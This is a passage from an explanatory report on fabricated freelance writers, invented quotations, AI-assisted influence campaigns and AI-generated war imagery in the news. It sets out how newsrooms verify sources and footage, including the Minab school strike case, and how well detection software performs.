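Sutherland told him that the invented quotation was "the sort of thing I might say". Sally Augustin, who appeared in the Dwell article, could not completely rule out having talked to Goldiee, and was happy with the words attributed to her. Joshua King, who edits the Scottish journal, said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected those people to say. Language models produce likely text, so an invented quotation will usually sound right to an editor. Expertise is more useful for catching false facts. The magazine editor who told Tobitt about a 3,000-word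 article full of impossible claims knew the subject well and saw the errors immediately.

Each publication that printed Goldiee gave her a credit to show the next one, and a retraction did not necessarily take that credit away. PS, a lifestyle site formerly called Pop Sugar, had removed two of her articles. Nancy Einhart, a former editor there, recalled that the articles had borrowed too heavily from other people's work, but in its notes, the site said only that they did not meet its editorial standards. Einhart told Hune-Brown that he was the third editor to ask her about Goldiee in a couple of months. These separate inquiries came at around the time The Guardian was publishing Goldiee.

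The Guardian piece was a personal essay about discovering underground music in England. It contained no quotations, so there was little to check apart from the author. Goldiee had told Hune-Brown that she lived in Toronto, but she had written elsewhere as an American and listed herself in a third place as based in Nigeria. An editor would have had to compare her articles to see the contradiction. The Guardian, Dwell, Outrider (a nonprofit that had published her on climate change) and the Scottish journal all removed her work after Hune-Brown's inquiries.

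Goldiee may well be a real person with a partly invented career. An actor's publicist confirmed that a writer by that name had interviewed him for Vogue Philippines. Hune-Brown also found a clumsy but apparently heartfelt essay from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and thinks its author comes from Nigeria or still lives there. She would have had a financial motive, since Outrider pays $1,000 an article and Dwell's rates start at 50 cents a word.

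Some writers claim bylines they don't have. One told a magazine editor they had written for The Guardian and The Washington Post but could link only to articles on Medium, where anyone can publish. When the editor asked about this, the writer claimed to have a "handshake deal" with the Post for a story later that year.

The Mississippi Free Press, an American nonprofit, published a column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026 and became suspicious when the author sent an invoice in a different name. The opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, had seen nothing odd in the column. He then tried the social media links in the author's emails, which were all dead or non-existent, and found that the author's portrait was AI-generated. Searching for the name together with a company from the author's résumé led him to another editor, who had detected the same writer's deception before publishing anything.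 Edwards then noticed similar signs in three more columns he had planned to run, and pulled them.

The Grind, a print magazine in Toronto, caught its fakes before publication but had to postpone its food issue in June 2025. One writer had described two immigrant-run restaurants in the city, with quotations and details of the interiors, but turned out to live outside Canada. The writer then admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors checked the other articles they had commissioned and strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them. When they asked the writers about their sources, some sent fake phone numbers and addresses. Asking for an interviewee's number is therefore not enough unless somebody also calls it.

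### Bogus Bylines

People with a political message can use the same method. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian campaign that the company calls Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented seven freelance writers, most of them supposedly American, and got almost 100 articles published or republished under their names between July 2025 and October 2026. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that roughly a dozen outlets ran the articles, most of them small or medium-sized.

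The operators worked much as a diligent freelancer would. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, explains that they gave ChatGPT an English draft and asked it to assess the text against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the changes they wanted, then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also set up social media profiles for several of the writers and had ChatGPT write a professional biography for one of them, "Michael Harrison". An editor who looked him up might have found earlier articles, a biography and several matching profiles, all from the same operators. Sizov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that OpenAI's image tools had produced the portrait of another writer, "Ervin B. Hoskins".

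In September 2026 the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly in Florida, published a column by Hoskins about the war with Iran. It came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the newspaper for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and suitable for his readers, and did not check who Hoskins was because he knew the supplier. PeaceVoice said it hadn't known about the deception either. The SalamPix pictures reached German newspapers in much the same way.

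Other outlets had varying control over what they published. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, carried Hoskins's work in its community section, where anyone can sign up and post without prior staff review, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, NBC News reported.

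An editor could have found a few warnings. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account in August, a month before the Florida column appeared. The transparency information on his accounts, which shows where an account's activity comes from, also pointed to Iran. OpenAI had much better evidence, which no editor has access to, because it could see people typing instructions in Persian and asking for articles by American freelancers.

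OpenAI suspected that a commercial firm was running the campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm. It is hard to say how many people the articles influenced. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that is a poor guide to how many people read a particular column. The campaign's social media comments got little response.

OpenAI said the operation closely resembled those of the pre-AI age and used AI to make some of the work easier. But Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut because it gave the operators English that read as authentic. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. The Alavi case suggests that a determined group with good writers could already do this without AI, and AI makes it possible for groups that lack them.

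Mina also points out that the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. Adlerstein could have checked every fact in the Hoskins column, found nothing wrong, and still misled his readers about who wrote it.

### Experts on request

Invented people also turn up in articles by real reporters. Journalists can post questions on request services, and people who offer themselves as experts reply. In April 2025 Press Gazette reported that British and American media were widely quoting experts who were fake or whose credentials looked dubious. Many of them replied so quickly that they were probably using AI. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories. Reach, the UK's largest commercial publisher, was among those that had quoted people who do not appear to be real.

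The companies that seem to have been behind this sold CBD oil, sex toys, vapes and essay-writing services. They wanted links from established news sites, which help a company's pages rank higher on Google. The quotation only had to be usable, so an ordinary comment about sleep or stress would do, and a reporter would have little reason to check the qualifications of someone who had said nothing controversial.

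### Errors from inside the trade

Some fabricated material came from people or companies that newsrooms already worked with. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to produce it for King Features, a Hearst syndication company, without telling the company. The Sun-Times ran the supplement containing the list without review by its editorial team, and did not tell readers that an outside company had supplied it. Searching for one of the invented titles would have exposed the problem, but nobody at the newspaper was responsible for checking.

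In 2023 Futurism, a technology site, found the portrait of a Sports Illustrated product reviewer for sale on a website that sells AI-generated headshots. The magazine's publisher said that its contractor, AdVon Commerce, had assured it that people wrote the reviews, some of them under pen names. Two of Futurism's sources said that AI had written at least some of the content, but the reviewer's name and face were false either way.

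Sometimes the owner of a publication invents the writers, and a commissioning editor can't stop them from being published. In early 2026 the marketing agency Clickout Media, which had taken over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider, fired staff and replaced them with AI writers that had fake pictures and biographies. The sites then filled with articles about casinos.

Editors do not reliably catch AI errors even when they know AI wrote the draft. CNET, an American technology site, published 77 short financial explainers that an in-house AI tool had helped to write. Its editors outlined the articles, then expanded and edited the drafts, expecting to find some errors. After someone pointed out factual errors in one article, CNET audited them all and issued corrections on 41. The editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that several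 others had minor faults such as transposed numbers. The tool dates from 2022, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

The New York Times has had two such cases. In January 2026 it published a review by Alex Preston, a freelancer, of the novel "Watching Over Her". A reader noticed that some of the language and details resembled an earlier review in The Guardian. Preston admitted that he had used an AI tool on his draft, that it had added material from the Guardian review, and that he had failed to spot and remove it. An editor would have had to know the Guardian review to notice the problem.

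Tobitt reports that the newspaper also presented an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him, though he had not said those words. Even a fair summary can become a false quotation if someone puts quotation marks around it. An honest reporter could make this mistake by copying text from a chatbot into notes and later taking it for an extract from a speech. Somebody would have to find the recording or the transcript to check the quotation, because asking whether the words sounded like him would not help, as with Goldiee's interviewees.

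### When the writing gave it away

In March 2026 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of an article in Crikey, an Australian news site. The author, Jo Tarnawsky, was a real person and a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister. She said she had used ChatGPT to check the text and suggest subheadings and better phrasing. Crikey removed the article and three earlier ones because its guidelines prohibit AI, though it admitted that it had not sent her the guidelines beforehand.

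Editors at The Grind first became suspicious because a writer was in the wrong country. Style also played some part, as they noticed American spellings, many dashes, and eloquent pitches followed by awkward emails.

The published cases probably understate how often bad prose gives a fake away, because when an editor recognises a chatbot's style in a pitch and turns it down, the public never hears about it. Lou Covey of Cyber Protection Magazine, quoted by Tobitt, needs no AI checker to reject such work, but also calls it indistinguishable from that of mediocre human writers. Style may be reason enough to reject a dull article, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it. Editors also enjoyed reading the fakes that got through. Einhart had really liked Goldiee's pitches, and Adlerstein admired the Hoskins column.

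Payment is a more useful clue, but only when the writer wants money. Blanchard and the Mississippi columnist gave themselves away because they had to supply a name and an account to get their fees. Someone running an influence campaign can offer the article for free, so the newspaper has no invoice to check.

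## The case for trained staff and a fixed order of checks

Nicholas Hune-Brown exposed Victoria Goldiee by contacting the people she had quoted, not by studying her sentences. Investigators who verify pictures and video argue that the same approach works for images. A generator can produce convincing footage of an explosion in a minute, but it can't supply a witness who filmed it, a street that matches the map, or a second clip from a stranger across the road. The investigators recommend that newsrooms check where an item came from and whether it fits the other evidence before examining the pixels.

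The fake pictures of Maduro's capture support the case for trained staff and a fixed order of checks. Weber's picture had few visible faults, but he was in Spain and could not have photographed an arrest in Caracas. His location would count against the picture even if it had lost its watermark. Hany Farid told Full Fact that heavy editing can damage or remove Google's watermark.

### From the first copy to a decision

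Checkers begin by saving the item, because the person who posted it may delete it. Alex Mahadevan, a journalist and trainer whose guide appears on GIJN, recommends downloading the original file, since a screen recording loses quality and metadata. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which archives war footage, also computes each file's hash, a string of characters derived from its contents. If anyone later edits the archived copy, its hash will no longer match the original one.

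Next, checkers look for the earliest copy. AFP's *How we work*, the written procedure of the agency's fact-checking team, describes a browser extension that cuts a video into stills, which a checker can run through several image search engines. Mirroring a picture can defeat these searches, so DW advises checkers to flip or crop a frame and try again.

After finding the earliest copy, a newsroom should try to reach the person who posted it. The golden rule at the BBC's desk for eyewitness material was to get that person on the phone, according to Nieman Lab's *From Nieman Reports* (2012). Someone who was there can describe what happened before and after the clip, and can send the original file and anything else they shot. GIJN reports that the World Press Photo Foundation similarly asks professionals for raw files and the sequence of images around a picture. AI can generate a sequence too,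 but a hoaxer who has prepared only one picture must then invent more, with a story to fit them, while an editor is asking questions.

The checker also looks for older uses of the footage, whatever the uploader says. ABC News cites a photograph that supposedly showed a Ukrainian girl confronting a Russian soldier. An image search leads to old articles about a Palestinian girl and an Israeli soldier in 2012. ABC also warns that these searches almost never find anything for breaking news video. An empty result doesn't show that a video is new or real, so the checker goes on to the next check.

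If the uploader sends the original file, its metadata may give the device, the time and the coordinates. Most social media platforms remove this information, although CNN noted during the invasion of Ukraine that Telegram kept it. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* describes how the agency verified a video of a mudslide after the earthquake in Ishikawa, Japan, on 1 January 2024. Its staff spoke to the person who had filmed it, got the original file and read the coordinates. Because people can alter metadata, the staff also compared the buildings, fences and hills in the video with Google Street View, and found the mudslide on a satellite image from the following day.

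Matching a scene to a map in this way is called geolocation. Checkers pick out things that don't move, such as a roofline, a junction or a row of pylons, and look for the same arrangement in satellite and street-level images. In April 2024 AFP examined a video that supposedly showed French armoured vehicles arriving in Odesa. An election poster in the frame pointed to a town in Poland, and AFP's Warsaw bureau obtained a photograph of the exact spot. The footage was real, but it had been filmed in Poland.

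Some scenes contain far fewer clues to their location. Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) concerns a clip of women in niqabs, supposedly in London, with only the end of a wall, some trees and a few blurry buildings behind them. AI helped Full Fact find the true location. Bellingcat, a collective that investigates using publicly available material, has tested 24 language models on locating footage and images, and Google's AI Mode did best. Bellingcat's researchers still want a person to confirm the answer, which is usually easier than finding it because the person only has to compare the footage with one place.

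Once a checker knows the place, shadows can give the time of day. On a given date, the sun's compass direction can be calculated for every minute, and an upright object's shadow points the opposite way. The checker measures the shadow's direction against a wall or kerb on the satellite image, adds 180 degrees, and uses a program such as SunCalc to look up when the sun was in that direction. Shadow length gives a second estimate of the time. On level ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan(*a*), where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon, so a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow means the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon.

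Shadows are much less useful for working out the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path on neighbouring days. Checkers therefore compare the weather in the footage with weather reports and look for anything they can date, such as a recently finished building.

They also look for other footage of the same event. The Washington Post's *How journalists tell real Ukraine videos from fakes* (2023) explains how its staff established the time and place of explosions over Kyiv by synchronising several social media videos. The Minnesota Star Tribune also synchronised bystanders' clips of federal officers shooting Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, using the gunshot spikes in the soundtracks. A second clip helps only if it has a separate origin, as Axios learned when it relied on false pictures and wrongly discredited a genuine video of a flag.

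Somebody has to make the final decision, usually with a few questions still open. First Draft (2015) graded the answer to each question in traffic-light colours because checkers can rarely be completely confident about every aspect of an eyewitness video.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian media reported at least 175 deaths. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), by a journalist who has covered Iran for two large American newspapers, describes the first checks on the footage.

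The author learned of the strike early in the morning, and a video soon circulated of a crowd outside a partly collapsed building. The author took stills from several points in the video and searched for them on Google, Bing and Yandex. The results showed that the video had first appeared that day.

A source said the school was next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The author spent about 30 minutes following the boulevard on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap, looking for a building with the right outline and trees. While confirming a likely spot, the author checked Telegram and found that someone had already matched the trees, kerb and building to a satellite image, which made the rest much quicker. Two other analysts, Chris Osieck and Anno Nemo, arrived at the same coordinates. The article treats these as independent matches, though its author had seen someone else's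 answer before finishing.

Meanwhile, supporters of Iran's former monarchy blamed a failed Iranian missile and posted a picture of the supposed launch. The picture showed snow-capped mountains and came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. This ruled it out as evidence but didn't establish who had hit the school. The author had no footage of the impact and no weapon fragments, so he or she left the question open in the article published on Monday 2 March.

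Better evidence came a week later, when Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, released a seven-second video of a missile hitting the compound beside the school. Editors had good reason to distrust it, since Iran was a party to the war and the SalamPix fakes had just come to light. *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school* (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, 2026) describes how Bellingcat's researchers first compared trees, walls, power poles and cables in the video with satellite images, and used shadows to check the time of day. They looked for signs of AI or other alteration only after these checks, and found none.

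In *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, Brumfiel (2026) separately checked the video for NPR, tracing the camera's position to a housing development under construction across the street and matching details such as the sign at the entrance to a clinic. The missile looked like a Tomahawk, and the US was the only country in the war that had them.

Iran's foreign ministry later released two more videos, which Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* analyses. The longer-range one shows at least ten missiles landing in 50 seconds. To find the camera, the researchers traced sightlines on satellite images. If a water tower stands directly in front of a building in the frame, the camera must be on the line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera is where the two lines cross. This put the camera at an electricity substation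 about 2.5 kilometres away.

Once the researchers had the camera's position, they could draw a line from it towards each explosion. The fourth, 14 seconds into the video, was in the area of the school. But a building inside the base stood about 100 metres from the school in the same direction, so they could not tell which building the missile had hit.

Shadows indicated that this video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30. A clip of the smouldering school was filmed between 11:00 and 12:00, and the video from Mehr between 13:30 and 14:30. Bellingcat concluded that there had been at least two waves of strikes and that the first had hit the school. It could not establish where Iranian media had found the missile fragments they said came from the school. It also asked the ministry whether a longer version of the footage existed, but got no reply.

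On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran for the strike. The New York Times and Reuters later reported that a preliminary US military investigation had found that an American strike probably hit the school.

It took about half an hour to find the school, and more than a week and several specialist teams to work out who had probably hit it. An editor deciding on the first day whether to show the crowd outside the building needed only the location and the date. The investigators also got usable evidence from a government with an obvious interest in the result, because they relied on details they could check themselves.

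### Who decides, and how much is enough

Written procedures differ mostly in their rules for doubtful cases. AFP's fact-checkers need at least two independent sources for the central claim of a fact-check. Their editors discuss the claim with them, decide what evidence they will need and edit the result. If the evidence isn't strong enough, AFP doesn't publish the fact-check. This rule protects AFP from wrongly calling something false, but readers can't take AFP's silence about a picture as a sign that it is genuine.

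In its 2023 guidance on generative AI, the Associated Press tells journalists not to use material if they have "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly everything from social media. In 2012, AP told clients that such material "cannot be absolutely verified" and listed the checks behind each video so that they could judge for themselves (Poynter, 2012). Its process required confirming both the source and the content of each clip separately.

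Reuters (2026) says that its visual verification team sorts through hundreds of photographs and videos a day and might publish a dozen. It doesn't say how many of the rest are fake and how many it couldn't confirm or didn't need. Staff trace the person who took the picture, compare the scene with maps, weather reports and other people's footage, and run every item through several AI detectors. Reuters doesn't specify a required number of sources. The journalists make the final call, which the agency says "gets more challenging by the day".

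At Bellingcat, fellow researchers review an article before editors do, and Bellingcat doesn't publish anything that falls short of its standards. Under its *Editorial Standards & Practices*, researchers treat anything from an anonymous source as a lead and must confirm it by methods that outsiders could repeat. This may be a better safeguard than requiring a fixed number of sources, since two sources can both have copied the same mistake. An employee must also check any result that a generative AI tool produces, such as a suggested location.

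Malachy Browne, who helped found the visual investigations team at The New York Times, also advises journalists to assume nothing and have experienced colleagues check their work. In GIJN's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the Future of Visual Investigations*, he says he has seen journalists at major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they didn't fully understand the methods. His first question is whether the event happened at all. He then plots every video, photograph and witness on a map and a timeline.

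A newsroom can also publish the part of a story it has confirmed. Star Tribune staff wanted to report that Jonathan Ross, the officer who shot Renee Good, had left the scene. They could track him across videos by his haircut but lost him for a few frames between clips, so they left that claim out and published the rest of their analysis.

The BBC has sometimes shown uncertain footage with a warning. iMediaEthics' *BBC to Flag User-Generated Content it can't 'Fully Authenticate'* describes an on-air warning telling viewers that the BBC had not fully authenticated a clip but, after further checks, believed it was genuine. Some of the Balkan sites that ran Weber's picture of Maduro also called it unconfirmed. But the BBC made checks before adding its warning, and a warning is little use to the audience if nobody has looked into the picture first.

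### Gibberish, hands and other visible faults

The best-known signs of an AI-generated picture are nonsense lettering and malformed hands. Generators learn what things usually look like from huge numbers of pictures, and the early ones often got spelling and anatomy wrong. They could produce marks that resembled writing from a distance, but a shop sign makes sense only if every character is correct and in the right order. Hands were difficult because fingers are small, bend into many positions and often hide one another.

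Shadows and straight lines could be wrong for similar reasons. Baig and Kietzmann noticed that the shadow of the Tehran gunman's right hand did not match the hand, and that the windows of one building in the Mahabad picture sat at different angles.

Newer generators make far fewer of these mistakes. Reuters describes odd fingers and unreadable background text as faults that were once common in AI images, and calls current output far more lifelike. Such faults are still worth looking for, because a real photograph is unlikely to show a street full of writing in no known alphabet. But as generators improve, the absence of faults becomes weaker evidence that an image is real, and someone trained to check details such as the number of fingers may become too confident when they find nothing wrong.

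Checkers have found newer clues in video. In March 2026 PolitiFact noted that some generators, including Google's Veo, could make clips of no more than eight seconds, so a short clip, or a longer one made of short pieces, might be synthetic. It also suggested listening for unnaturally quiet backgrounds and unintelligible voices. A clip's length could be a reason to check it more closely, but an editor who rejected all short videos would have thrown out important evidence, because the genuine Mehr video of the missile in Minab lasted seven seconds.

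Other clues reflect the hoaxer's taste more than the software. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI fakes about the Iran war in two weeks and found that they tended to look like action films, with mushroom clouds and glowing missiles, while people usually film real strikes from far away and at night. Henk van Ess, who trains journalists in online research, advises them to be suspicious of footage that looks too polished or suits a story too neatly. These habits are easy to change, though. Weber removed the polish by asking for a grainy photograph.

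### Time, people and missing evidence

Critics of manual checking point first to the amount of material. In *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026) call manual checking "near-impossible" given how fast AI produces fakes. They have an interest in saying so because they built software to help with the task, but their team includes staff from AFP, which does this work every day. Reuters had 15 people on its visual verification team in 2024, according to PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster. The team works around the clock, so assuming ordinary working hours, only three or four would be on duty at a time.

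Defenders of a fixed order can reply that it saves time because the quick checks come early. The Slovenian agency's flotilla picture would have failed an image search in a minute or two, so nobody would have needed to measure a shadow.

Software can also speed up the routine steps. The tool built by Milner and colleagues is part of the same browser extension that AFP's checkers use. The extension has more than 140,000 users and combines image search, metadata readers and synthetic-image detectors. Overall satisfaction with the tool was 3.56 out of 5 among the 72 people they surveyed at a fact-checking conference, which suggests that people found it useful but not transformative.

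The work still costs money, and Browne expects shrinking newsroom budgets to become a major problem, especially outside the large organisations. Mahadevan is more optimistic and says a newsroom can start without a team of 20 or a six-figure budget, since many of the tools are free. Van Ess estimates that 60% to 70% of visual forensics is human rather than technical, and thinks reporters who look closely and ask the right questions can do it without a doctorate in AI. That may be true of an image search, but most general reporters could not work out the sightlines in Minab.

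Smaller newsrooms can share specialists. European public broadcasters worked together to locate the Minab school, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, and amateur investigators publish many of their matches online. A reporter who could not have found the school alone could still check someone else's coordinates against the video in a few minutes.

The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that accounts posing as investigators have begun passing off AI-generated satellite images as real intelligence. Tal Hagin, who exposed a faked picture of a radar base, says these accounts exploit the trust that genuine analysts have earned.

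Real satellite images can also become scarce when journalists need them most. During the Iran war, Planet Labs, which runs the world's largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on releasing high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor withheld images of US and allied bases. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders.

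Even so, checkers can often use old images for geolocation. The brightly coloured walls of the Minab school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Checkers need recent images to confirm damage, and some were still available. Ireland's public broadcaster, for example, used Vantor's pictures from 2 March to show damage at the Natanz nuclear site in Iran. But checkers might have no current picture to test a claim about an American base, like the one the Tehran Times illustrated with a doctored image.

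A match with a map is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Brumfiel argues that AI-generated videos rarely contain the details of a specific place unless it is a well-known landmark, so the local details in the Minab video counted in its favour. That reasoning applies to videos generated from a typed description, but Reuters points out that a hoaxer can also give the software a photograph of a real place and have it alter the scene. The image of the enlarged fire near Erbil airport would have matched the map because the original photograph did.

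Other footage is the best protection against this. Bellingcat found a second video of the Minab missile impact, shot from another position. Both videos came from Iranian official or semi-official sources, so they were not fully independent, but a Planet satellite image from 4 March also showed damage to the buildings.

A close-up may give a checker nothing to match. After the attack on the school, Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. A close-up of a bag on the ground shows no skyline or street sign, and there might be no second photograph of it. A newsroom could ask the embassy who took the picture, and leave it out if the embassy had no good answer. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE used Google's watermark detector to confirm that the picture came from Google's AI.

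## The case for detection software

Software exposed the schoolbag picture when there was little else to check. Supporters of detection software also argue that only software can look at everything a newsroom receives. A person who spent one minute on each of the 140,000 agency images DW receives a day would need more than 2,300 hours, or close to 300 eight-hour shifts. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) timed five commercial detectors. The fastest took 175 milliseconds per image and could get through DW's daily intake in under seven hours, even one image at a time. The slowest took 21.9 seconds and would have to process about 36 images at once to keep up.

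Software can also check pictures that nobody has reason to doubt. A detector could have checked the fake from Mahabad the day it arrived, years before anyone suspected its supplier.

### What a clean result means

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures of detection in practice to people treating it as a single task. Newsrooms use several kinds of software, and a clean result means something different for each.

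The most common kind of detection software is a classifier. Its developers train it on large collections of pictures labelled genuine or generated, adjusting it until its output separates the two. It then gives each new file a score between 0 and 1, and the user treats anything above a threshold, usually 0.5, as synthetic. The developers don't have to specify which features matter. Many generators, for example, enlarge an image while building it, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail that the classifier can use.

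A low score from a detector means that a picture doesn't much resemble the fakes in the detector's training data. The picture could still come from a generator released last month. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfake detection at the University at Buffalo, says in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) that detectors go out of date if their training data lacks the newest kinds of fake.

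Forensic analysis examines a single file for traces of its history. The whole frame of a genuine photograph has usually gone through the same lens, sensor and compression, so if one region has different noise or compression, someone may have pasted it in or altered it. This works best on an original file from a camera. Social media platforms resize and recompress uploads, which can erase these traces, so finding none in a picture from X is only weak evidence that the picture is unaltered.

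Watermark readers search for a mark that a generator's maker deliberately adds, such as Google's SynthID. Finding one is strong evidence that someone used that company's software, but a missing mark rules out very little, because editing can damage marks and, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, watermarking depends on companies choosing to take part.

A simpler method is to compare a picture with fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed. InVID-WeVerify, the browser extension used at AFP, does this with a database of debunked images, as Milner and colleagues describe. The comparison doesn't require estimating how the picture was made. It might have stopped the Taiwanese outlets that published the fake image of Maduro's cell, if someone had already added the image to the database.

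The extension also includes forensic filters and a reader for content credentials. About 61% of the people surveyed by Milner and colleagues said they used the extension often or very often. In response to user feedback, the developers added pop-ups that explain what each classifier measures and how to interpret its results. An editor who confuses a classifier's low score with a missing watermark could draw the wrong conclusion from either.

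### Accuracy on pictures that people shared

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) introduces a new detector and compares it with existing ones on 24 sets of images. Most recent detectors were close to perfect on the sets that researchers have traditionally used for testing, but most did clearly worse on images that platforms had compressed and resized. On pictures from the latest generators, the new detector scored 96.3%, while no existing one scored above 90.0%.

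The paper also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine pictures passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The new detector scored 93.7% across all the sets, and the best existing one scored 88.0%. Either would be useful to a newsroom if it performed as well on the newsroom's own pictures.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test much closer to a newsroom's problem. It pairs 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had circulated, most of them to support a claim, with 638 credited photographs of similar subjects. The researchers found the fakes by following news events, fact-checks and social media posts. On average, the ten classifiers tested caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One classifier, which the researchers had trained themselves, averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight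 other collections but scored 61% on this one, where it missed more than three quarters of the fakes.

Small edits caused much of the difficulty. The researchers had the originals for 20 of the edited pictures, and for 17 of those pairs, most of the 24 tools they tested accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the tools distinguished the edited picture from the original. Nearly all of such a picture is genuine, which leaves little evidence of editing for a classifier that gives the whole frame one score.

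The sample is biased because it includes only fakes whose origins someone had documented. It therefore leaves out any forgery good enough to escape exposure, and probably many crude ones that nobody bothered to debunk. It is hard to say whether the average fake reaching a picture desk is easier or harder to detect than these, but editors need most help with fakes that other people have believed.

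The best evidence for detection software comes from commercial products. Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 tools on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake and 21 genuine. Neural Defend caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged three genuine images. Reality Defender caught 83.5% and wrongly flagged two. The better-known Hive and Sightengine flagged no genuine images but caught only 30% and 25% of the fakes.

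The test is too small to establish how often any of these products raises a false alarm. A product that correctly labelled all 21 genuine pictures could still have a false-alarm rate above 10%. Overall accuracy figures can also mean little, because a program that labelled every picture fake would have scored 79% on this test.

Hive's scores sorted the pictures in Deshmukh and colleagues' test well, even though most of the fakes fell below the standard threshold of 0.5. In a randomly chosen pair of one fake and one genuine picture, the fake got the higher score 90% of the time. A newsroom that tested Hive on its own archive could set a lower threshold to catch more fakes, but it would also get more false alarms.

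Products also apply different standards for what to flag. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, took 15 genuine photographs related to the Iran war and used AI to make two versions of each. One version improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the photograph's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors. AI or Not caught all 15 of the seriously altered pictures, while Sightengine caught five. The share of lightly edited pictures flagged ranged from 27% to 93% across the tools. The tools gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images.

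A co-founder of ScamAI said his company's software treats any AI filter as manipulation. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for wholly generated or heavily edited pictures, and that the company also sells more sensitive models. Both policies are reasonable, but an editor needs to know which one a product follows. A strict detector might have flagged the flattering portrait of Alex Pretti, but it would also flag many harmless pictures brightened on a phone.

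Stuart Thompson of The New York Times tested more than a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026, making over 1,000 scans. He reports in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* that the tools were better at recognising real images than fake ones. Many spotted a simple generated picture of two people laughing, but they struggled with one of an invented seaport. Most accepted a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had altered. Only a few could analyse video, with mixed results. The tools did best with sound, and two of the seven that could check audio identified artificial voices even after heavy alteration.

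People who set out to deceive a newsroom can try to remove the traces that detectors rely on, and Lyu says they become very good at it. He defends detection anyway, because he wants to make deception harder than "just a few clicks on the screen". Many of the fakes that reached the news took no more effort than that to make. Weber, for example, typed one line and cropped off a logo.

### How the share of fakes changes the value of a flag

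How far to trust a detector's flag depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, the share of fakes among the items it checks. As an illustration, suppose that 0.1% of 140,000 images a day are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine images. It would catch 126 of the 140 fakes and wrongly flag about 2,797 of the 139,860 genuine images. Only about 4% of its roughly 2,923 flags would be correct.

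Suppose that staff use the same detector only on items they already have reason to doubt, and that 30% of these are fake. Out of 1,000 such items, the detector flags 270 of the 300 fakes and 14 of the 700 genuine ones. This time about 95% of the flags are right.

| Illustrative figures | Whole agency feed | Items already under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 140,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes among them | 140 | 300 |
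| Fakes caught | 126 | 270 |
| Fakes missed | 14 | 30 |
| Genuine items wrongly flagged | about 2,797 | 14 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 4% | about 95% |

If *b* is the base rate (the share of items that are fake), *r* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine items wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are correct is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When fakes are rare, most flags are false alarms unless *f* is tiny. For at least half the flags on the agency feed to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine picture in 1,100. None of the tests described above is large enough to show that a product's false-alarm rate is that low.

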